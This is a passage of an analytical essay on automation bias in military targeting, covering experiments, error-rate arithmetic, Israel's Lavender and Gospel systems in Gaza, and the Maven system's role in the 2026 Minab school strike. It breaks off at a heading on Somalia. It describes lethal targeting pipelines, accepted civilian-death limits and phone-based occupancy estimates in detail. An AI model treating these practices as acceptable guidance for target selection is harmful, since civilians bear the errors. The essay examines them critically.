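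The effect in the 1993 experiment disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which might suggest that an analyst with one job has little to worry about. Lyell and Coiera found otherwise. Automation bias also occurred in single tasks, typically when people had to diagnose something and the advice was hard to verify. Deciding whether a truck is a missile launcher is a task of that kind. (Their evidence has gaps, since few of the studies tested whether the errors exceeded those of people without automation by more than chance.)

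Rarity also makes errors harder to catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, when half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time.

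The second reading took place in a laboratory, so the rarity of cancers was not the only difference. But the radiologists did worse in the clinic, even though they had more reason to try hard there because they believed the patients were real. If analysts search for software errors as radiologists search for cancers, *d* will fall as *e* falls. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong would then overstate the share of mistakes analysts catch on an ordinary shift.

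This relationship does little harm while the software stays accurate. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time and analysts catch 30% of its mistakes, they act on seven wrong recommendations in 1,000, which is better than the best case in the table. But if the enemy changes its decoys or a supplier replaces the model, and the error rate *e* rises to 15%, analysts who learned their habits from the accurate system may still catch only 30% of mistakes. They would then act on 105 wrong recommendations in 1,000.

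*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research in which people tried harder when a teammate performed badly. But people can only adjust this way if they notice the bad performance. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students most easily misled on the last question were those whose feedback had confirmed that the model was right four times in a row.

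Experts can also be slow to notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, which resembles a sales demonstration or a test that uses only easy images. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%, compared with about 80% for both groups when the suggestion was right. A catch rate of 30% is therefore plausible, even among professionals.

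### Would people do better without the software?

The best counterargument is that people make many mistakes on their own. Suppose unaided analysts err in 12% of cases, or 120 out of 1,000. Even the worst result in the table, 105 errors, is slightly better, which supports the Pentagon's case against waiting for thorough tests.

The evidence supports this argument. Across 1,955 comparisons, *AutoAnalysis* found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, which would put the average aided person ahead of roughly 70% of unaided people. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 8% of dangerous prescriptions when the alerts worked, 78% when they failed and 49% with no alerts. If those rates held, the alerts would reduce missed dangers overall as long as they failed in fewer than about three in five cases.

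So a mediocre system with careless users may well be better than no system. But this comparison leaves out the same software with its faults repaired and its users checking properly, which makes 10 errors in the example. It also depends on everything else staying equal when the software arrives, which is unlikely in war.

Militaries buy such software largely to make more decisions. At an error rate of 10.5%, a unit that handles 1,150 cases in the time it once took to handle 1,000 will already act on more errors than before. Kahn and colleagues write that AI decision support is a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Greater volume also brings more correct decisions, and a commander under missile attack may reasonably accept more errors in exchange. But the people killed in a mistaken strike gain nothing from the correct decisions, so the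 total number of errors matters as well as the rate.

A simple count also treats all errors alike. Suppose one in 60 of the analysts' 120 errors would lead to a strike on a crowded building, compared with one in 20 of the software's 105 errors. The analysts' errors would then include two such strikes and the software's about five. The analysts' errors could instead be the worse ones, since tired people make terrible mistakes too. Without tests that record what kinds of mistakes the software makes, nobody can say which case is more likely.

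Software also repeats the same error for every user. Suppose that a unit acts only when two analysts agree. If they work unaided and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in about 14 of 1,000 cases. If both use the software that is wrong 15% of the time, and each catches 30% of its mistakes, they will both accept about 74 wrong recommendations. The second analyst removes almost nine-tenths of the errors in the unaided unit and less than a third in the aided one. (People also tend to stumble over the same difficult images, so the figure of 14 is optimistic.)

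A majority vote would be worse still. Three analysts who each accept 70% of the software's wrong recommendations will accept 78% of them by majority. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in practice. When targets were so rare that the average person missed more than half of them, pooling more people's judgments raised the miss rate.

Agreement between sources persuades people even when it doesn't make the advice more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system that combined several sources gave correct advice 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or conflicted, but people followed the advice more when the sources agreed. Two headquarters that receive the same false label from the same model could easily treat the match as confirmation, much as the Patriot batteries may have done with their ghost tracks.

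Finally, the 105 errors do not include good advice that analysts wrongly reject. If *r* is the share of right recommendations that they reject, the total number of errors is

*N* × [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*]

In the worst case in the table, 850 of the 1,000 recommendations are right. Rejecting just 2% of those 850 adds 17 errors, which brings the total to 122 and eliminates the advantage over unaided analysts. A 2% rejection rate is not unusually high, since the medical students overrode correct alerts in 8% of cases.

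The same calculation shows that making analysts more suspicious to cure over-trust can increase total errors. Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong recommendations they catch from 30% to 80%, but also leads them to reject 10% of the right ones, when previously they rejected none. They now act on only 30 wrong recommendations instead of 105, but they reject 85 right ones, some of which might identify launchers that go on to fire. Total errors rise from 105 to 115.

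## Lavender and target selection in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army checked a targeting system called Lavender, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and approved it for wide use in Gaza anyway. Much of their testimony describes commanders who knew about the errors and accepted them, unlike the commander in the worked example, who could not tell how often the software was wrong. People nonetheless often cite Lavender as an example of trusting AI too much. Keating (2026), for instance, writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that human overreliance on AI may already have led to civilian casualties in Gaza.

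### What Lavender and the Gospel did

Lavender rated people, while the Gospel picked out buildings and other structures to attack. Both came from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. The rating estimated how likely a person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza, or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

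Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a close relative of it, uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method that a Unit 8200 officer described in a 2023 presentation. The developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a very large group of people whose status nobody has checked. The software finds what the confirmed militants have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they match. A high score means that someone's data look like a militant's, so a militant's brother or a police officer can also score highly.

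In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list phone locations, payments, video surveillance and family relations among the data involved. Dwoskin investigated both systems for The Washington Post in December 2024, in an article reprinted in the NZ Herald. Three people told Dwoskin that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files.

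The Gospel combined the output of hundreds of algorithms. It could find tiny changes in years of satellite images that could indicate a buried rocket launcher. One former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to add 50 targets a year in Gaza and the Gospel produced 100 a day. According to Human Rights Watch, its targets also included the family homes of suspected militants and civilian structures that the army hit to put pressure on the population.

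For a person whom Lavender rated, people could affect the outcome at five points:

1. Data scientists chose who counted as a known militant in the training data.
2. Officers set the threshold, the rating above which someone became a possible target.
3. An analyst reviewed the name.
4. Officers estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. (A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when the person arrived home.)
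5. A commander approved the strike.

The training data and the threshold largely determined how many wrong names the analyst received, but the public dispute is mostly about the analyst's review.

### The officers' account

Six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war spoke anonymously to Abraham. Four of them said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. This was the peak number of potential targets, not the number of people the army attacked.

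The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. From then on, officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking only that the target was a man. The army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women, so officers took a female voice on the phone as a sign of a mistake.

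This check could catch a militant's wife using his phone, but not his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to another man caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The army still assessed the likely harm to civilians afterwards, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole decision to strike. But two officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

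The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it lasted only for the first week or two. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender marked. If the first officer is right, the bombing was ending just as the army approved the lists, and the approval led to far fewer deaths than the figure of 37,000 suggests. Each officer may have seen only part of the operation.

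### What the sample check could establish

Drawing names at random is the right way to run such a check, and several hundred is a respectable number. Abraham does not give the exact size. Suppose that it was 300 and that 30 names were wrong. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/300) ≈ 0.017

A margin of about two standard errors around 10% gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. On a list of 37,000 similar names, about 2,600 to 4,800 people would be listed by mistake.

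The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, and there are signs that the staff also used a bad definition of a correct answer. According to Abraham, they checked whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", yet he describes the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also employed police officers and rescue workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff checking the sample also classified them this way, they counted some civilians as correct identifications, and the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10%.

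The staff may also have repeated Lavender's mistakes. If they confirmed a name from the same phone records Lavender had used, a borrowed phone would have misled them too. Abraham does not report what evidence they used.

A 10% error rate for names does not mean a 10% error rate for strikes, because the army could identify a militant correctly and still bomb his house when he was out. The officers said this had happened on several occasions.

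### Lower thresholds and a changing population

The check's result applies only to people like those in the sample. B. said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative covered police and civil defence workers.

If people with higher ratings are more likely to be militants, names added by lowering the threshold will be wrong more often than those already on the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 names, of which 40% are wrong. The list now has 37,000 names and 8,800 errors, an error rate of about 24%, but an officer who remembers the sample check will still think the rate is 10%.

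The error rate can also rise while the threshold stays the same. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them civilians. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600. If that rose to one in 300, the number of wrong names would double to 7,400, and 18% of the list would be wrong even if the software still found as many real militants. Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem with aircraft.

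The war made such a rise likely. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, where more than a million people lived, to move south. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, because they lose them or give them to friends and relatives. A new address or phone might be a weak sign of militancy in peacetime, but it is very little evidence when half the population has one. The staff took their sample about a week after the evacuation order, so it may have captured some of these changes but not later ones.

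### The military's denial

The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In a statement to The Guardian, reproduced in full as the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack.

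The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) later published a longer explanation and updated it in October 2026. Under its procedures, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is. The military also says that the tools make errors less likely by helping analysts find relevant information. This claim has some merit, since nobody could sort that much raw intelligence by hand.

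The military's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with its own earlier descriptions. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He may have meant a tool other than Lavender, but the military has not identified one.

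The rest of the denial mostly describes what the rules require. Officers can break rules or receive orders that override them, so the rules are weak evidence of what happened in October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the two accounts as partly compatible because both allow for analysis by a machine followed by a human check. The accounts disagree about what the person doing that check did.

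*NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor, revived the argument in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the military replied that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and complained that it could not answer specific allegations because the film-makers had not shown it the film.

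### The Washington Post's account

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people and found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

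Kahn and colleagues rely on this article when they call the claim of seconds-long review "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They are right that review did not always take seconds, and that 20 seconds was never the time for a whole strike decision. But the article also confirms the main point of B.'s story, that the only check was sometimes of the target's sex. The article supports Abraham's account of some units at some times, and contradicts it only as a description of all units.

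Dwoskin's article also describes a flawed way of estimating how many civilians were in a building. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, estimated from this how many people were present, and divided that by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed small children and people whose phones had run out of battery. Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, so buildings would have looked emptier as phones ran down. A commander who trusted the green light could make an omission error by missing the people inside. The soldier who described the method was stunned by how crude it was, but his unit had orders to use it.

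### How much weight the sources can bear

Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Much of the coverage also relies on the same few people. The Guardian's version, available as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, used the same six testimonies as Abraham, so it is not independent confirmation. Dwoskin's interviews are better support, though some of the same officers may have spoken to both reporters.

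Some of the witnesses defended the system. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer defended accepting the AI's margin of error when targeting junior militants. People who approve of a practice have little reason to invent faults in it, so the 10% figure and the accounts of brief review are more believable. The witnesses are less reliable on totals, because an officer in one targeting room would not see the whole campaign.

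Other research supports the account of the technology more strongly than the account of the review. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) used internal documents and interviews, and identified faulty data and flawed algorithms as possible causes of errors in target selection. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when and where the army used any of these tools. The account of the sample check rests on Abraham's sources, and the army has not published its data.

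### Automation bias or an accepted error rate?

Analysts can approve wrong names because of automation bias, or because a commander knows that the system is wrong one time in ten, accepts this error rate, and tells them not to check. The same wrong names get through in both cases, but in the second the analysts may already know that the system makes mistakes. Training them to be more sceptical would then change little unless they also had the time and authority to reject a name.

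The evidence supports a command decision better than automation bias. According to the officers, the army measured Lavender's error rate before it approved the lists, and then expected officers to treat the output almost as an order. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. The cut from two human sources to one was a rule change, not a lapse by analysts. Skitka's students ignored gauges they were supposed to read, whereas B. did what the army asked. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments tended to distrust AI advice when a strike would harm many civilians, which also makes it less likely that analysts approved so many names simply because they trusted Lavender.

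Pressure for targets came from the top. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and replied "I don't care about targets" when told that the army had no more approved ones. The essay is openly partisan and the quotation is second-hand, but it fits B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more targets.

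Lack of time does not fully explain the short review either. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Three minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to 1,850 hours, or about six hours per soldier. Five hours on each name would have taken every soldier 77 eight-hour shifts. The army could not have investigated the whole list thoroughly at the speed it wanted, but it had time for a somewhat better check than listening for a man's voice.

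The officer who defended the error rate argued that there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. That argument would be strong if people would otherwise have chosen the same number of targets by hand and made more mistakes. But according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes in earlier wars. Without Lavender, it would probably have attacked far fewer junior militants at home, so a fair comparison would weigh some of the strikes against no strike at all.

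The limit on civilian deaths per strike probably mattered more than Lavender's mistakes. If 1,000 strikes each killed the marked man and five civilians in his house, and 100 of the marked men were not militants, the strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. With perfect identification and no replacement targets, the army would carry out 900 strikes and kill 4,500 civilians. Removing every identification error would therefore cut civilian deaths by about 12%, and the remaining deaths would result from the decision to bomb militants at home with their families.

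Automation bias is still part of the explanation. B. said that his colleagues checked more carefully at first and stopped after Lavender kept getting names right, much as people in experiments watch reliable automation less closely. Senior commanders reading daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so they could not adjust their trust. The military's denial, if true, would also strengthen the case for bias. If its rules required an independent examination of every name throughout the war, analysts who spent 20 seconds on a name were trusting the machine against orders.

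The army may have trusted Lavender too much. It had some basis for expecting a 10% error rate at the threshold it had tested, but much less at lower thresholds. The officers do not mention the army checking a new sample after it lowered the threshold. If it did not, nobody knew the new error rate, so commanders who still assumed 90% accuracy had not knowingly accepted it.

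## The Maven system and the school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officers had trusted a building record that was years out of date, much as commanders in Gaza may have kept trusting an outdated accuracy check. Critics quickly blamed AI because the officers running the campaign used a program called the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets. Later reports have blamed inattentive analysts, unconnected databases, hurried commanders and, in one account, too much reliance on AI.

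### From sensor data to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google worked on the project until 2018 and left after protests about its involvement in targeting. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took Google's place. Its Maven Smart System combines the video with many other kinds of data.

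Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, writes that the program condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Software takes in satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and marks objects such as vehicles.
2. Maven displays the results in one place, so that staff need not switch between systems.
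3. It suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them.
4. It helps them plan the attack, including the fuel and munitions.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

Maven is therefore a decision-support system. (It is also separate from the weapons themselves, so it is arguable whether the testing duties in Directive 3000.09 cover it.)

Language models were used before the third step. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both could be true if Maven based its suggestions partly on Claude's summaries. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

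The best-known figure for Maven's speed is a reported rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added. The higher number is probably the system's capacity, because the US military said it hit 6,000 targets in Iran in the first two weeks, or about 430 a day.

Even unused capacity matters, because somebody has to review what the system produces. If 100 reviewers each worked eight hours a day, they would have 48 minutes per target with 1,000 targets a day, but less than 10 minutes with 5,000. If one target record in 500 were dangerously wrong, the larger daily list would contain 10 such records instead of two.

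Few public figures exist for Maven's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has changed too much since 2024 for those figures to describe it now. They also measure how well it recognises objects in images, whereas the Minab site was a fixed location that had been on American lists for years.

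### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above. When staff heard that war had begun, they started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Many parents later said the strike came 30 minutes or less after the first call.

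The first missile hit at about 11:20 a.m. and a second followed, according to accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war. Witnesses disagree about how much time passed between the two. A teacher in the schoolyard said it was less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had time to move pupils into a prayer room and call parents before the second missile hit that room.

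Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media first reported 168 deaths. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children, none of them older than 13.

American outlets reported higher numbers. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. That total may come from mistaking the early total of 168 for the number of children.

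The two later counts are the most reliable because they are based on named people. They are not fully independent, since Airwars worked partly from the prosecutor's list, but Airwars looked for separate evidence of each death. The government also cut its own figure by 12, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to exaggerate the toll.

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran itself had hit the school. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk cruise missile. The administration has still not formally accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, which is running the war, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost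 immediately that the school site had been struck.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The target record had once been correct, because the building used to be part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a legal and security publication, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school also gained a sports field and blue and pink walls, and it had had an online presence for years. Albergotti adds that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

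An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

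In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the analyst's concerns were "ignored" (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, commanders never saw the concerns, so they could not have ignored them. The repeated reviews make it possible that someone did see the note and left the building on the list, which would be worse. Kaine also asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern.

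The military was also using seven-year-old images, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. Their age does not fully explain the mistake, because if the figure is right, the images date from about 2019, when the fence and the public entrances had been there for more than two years. A careful look at the images might have been enough to catch the mistake, and the analyst who wrote the note evidently took a careful look at about that time.

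Central Command's officers then produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In March, investigators did not yet know how that data had reached Central Command.

Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July, that databases displayed warnings about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the software staff use to develop targets.

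Two further checks might have caught the error. The first is target vetting, an optional step in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The second is a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed something odd would normally ask for software to compare new and old satellite images. This procedure is weak because the software looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious.

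Most of the people most likely to become suspicious of a target had gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from 10 people to one.

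Those cuts may have mattered more than one would expect from the numbers. A targeting officer mainly checks whether a site still has military value, and this one was next to a real base. The lost staff, whose job was to look for civilians, would have started by asking who used each building, and a web search would have told them. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, though they were speaking of American operations in general and not of Minab.

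### What the sources blame

Several groups of officials have explained the strike to reporters, nearly always anonymously. On 18 September, Bloomberg News published the account most critical of AI. Its sources called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures". They said Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets.

| Account | Main explanation | Role of AI |
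|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Outdated data, a common human error in war | Unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed changes in images and public information about the school | Did not cause the error and might have prevented it |
| Los Angeles Times | The analyst's note and the target database were in separate systems | Not among the two central failures |
| Cohen, July | Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Not discussed as a cause |
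| Bloomberg News, September | Rushed planning, gaps in the data and cuts to civilian-protection staff | Overreliance on AI was one of several failures |

The accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. All of them could be true if the bad record existed long before Maven, commanders were in a hurry, and officers then expected the software to catch more than it did. Albergotti and Bloomberg disagree only about the last point.

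Bloomberg's sources spoke later than Albergotti's, which is some reason to prefer them. Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, about a month before the general leading the independent inquiry submitted a report. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him concerned how the United States normally selects targets. This is good evidence of the procedure but weaker evidence of whether anyone followed it that week. Still, Bloomberg's sources have not publicly explained who relied on AI, for which decision, or what went unchecked as a result.

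Albergotti also writes that AI would be unlikely to make this error, but that depends on the information the AI uses. Software that searched Iranian websites or compared satellite pictures would probably have found the school, but if it took its labels from the official target database, it would have labeled the school a naval facility faster than a person would have.

Two other facts often come up in the argument, but neither does much to settle it. The first is that officers used Maven in the campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. We would therefore expect it to have been involved in a disastrous strike whether or not it contributed to the mistake.

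The second is that a human made the decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. He is probably right, but that doesn't rule out automation bias, which is a mistake made by people who have the final call. The same article attributes to Bloomberg the more relevant claim that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, there was at least a machine recommendation that someone could have trusted too much.

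### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias is a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that it occurred. To show it, investigators would need evidence that the software made a recommendation, that the officers could have checked a better source, and that they skipped the check because they trusted the software. Bloomberg has reported a recommendation, and better sources clearly existed, since the school was visible in satellite images and listed online. But there is no public evidence that the officers skipped the check because they trusted the software.

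Officers could easily have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners working without a recommendation algorithm relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. Similarly, a reviewer in 2026 who read "naval facility" in the Minab file was trusting a record that people had entered and failed to correct.

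If CNN's sources are right, some officers overrode a correct warning from the software, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that the officers reportedly did it to move faster, not because they distrusted the software.

The commanders may also have learned to discount such alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence and four of them have since become civilian sites. An officer who dismisses every warning will be right 99.8% of the time. Parasuraman and Riley described this false-alarm problem.

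By the same numbers, dismissing the warnings was still a bad decision. If each re-check takes 20 minutes, 2,000 of them take about 670 hours, and 50 analysts could finish in less than two working days. Two days might be too long if an enemy attack were already under way, but the United States and Israel chose when this war began and could have done the re-checks first.

The case for overreliance is stronger at the level of the organisation. The Pentagon adopted a system that produces targets faster, and cut the staff who looked for civilians near them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that people might come to rely too heavily on the software's output and cut short their own checks. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career over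 two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Yet it is unclear whether the department cut those staff because it trusted software to replace them. Allam links the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". A department that cares less about civilian harm will employ fewer people to prevent it, whatever it thinks of AI. As with Lavender, outside observers may be unable to distinguish misplaced trust in AI from a willingness to accept risk.

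Maven's records could resolve much of this uncertainty. They might show whether the site appeared as a recommendation, whether the warning was on the same screen, and which images the reviewers opened. The inquiry's interviews would help too, but Cohen reports that Central Command has let only a handful of officers see them. That restriction also kept commanders who were still bombing Iran from learning from them.

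The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. Cohen's sources thought that leaders were trying to limit political damage. A year earlier, a similar review had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review and that the failures went back years. The inquiry's report was still unpublished in late October.

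### What Central Command changed

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report from September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information, and the command has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

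These changes address the error at Minab fairly directly. A school with a website, a business listing and a painted playground is about the easiest case for an automated search of public sources. The software also fixes the weakness in the old image-comparison procedure, because it searches without waiting for a tired reviewer to become suspicious.

But Maven still cannot correct the official target database. If it identifies a building as a school, a person must change the record, as someone should have done in 2019. Otherwise, the next team to open the file through another system will see the old label. Commanders could also bypass the new flags. They bypassed the old warnings because they were able to, and the published descriptions of the changes do not mention a rule that strikes on flagged targets must wait.

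Over-trust could return in a less visible form as well. Reviewers may begin to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is safe to attack, and make an omission error when the software misses something. Suppose a list contains 10 civilian sites with outdated records, of which human reviewers alone would find six and the AI re-check flags eight. Reviewers should find about one of the other two if they examine the rest of the list as carefully as before, but they will miss both if they stop looking.

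Two missed sites are better than four, so the re-check can save lives even if it makes people less careful. The benefit disappears if the military uses the time saved to attack more targets. With five times as many targets and the same share of bad records, the list would include 50 civilian sites with outdated records. A re-check that catches 80% would miss 10 of them.

The sites that the AI re-check misses are also likely to be the ones that people find hard to identify. A clinic in a private house, for example, may have no website and no sign on its roof. An enemy could also try to protect a real base by listing it online as a school, and analysts who see many such fakes will start to take the AI's flags less seriously. The re-check is most useful when it draws on sources that the target database did not use, because agreement based on the database's old label is not new evidence.

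### Maven's record in Somalia

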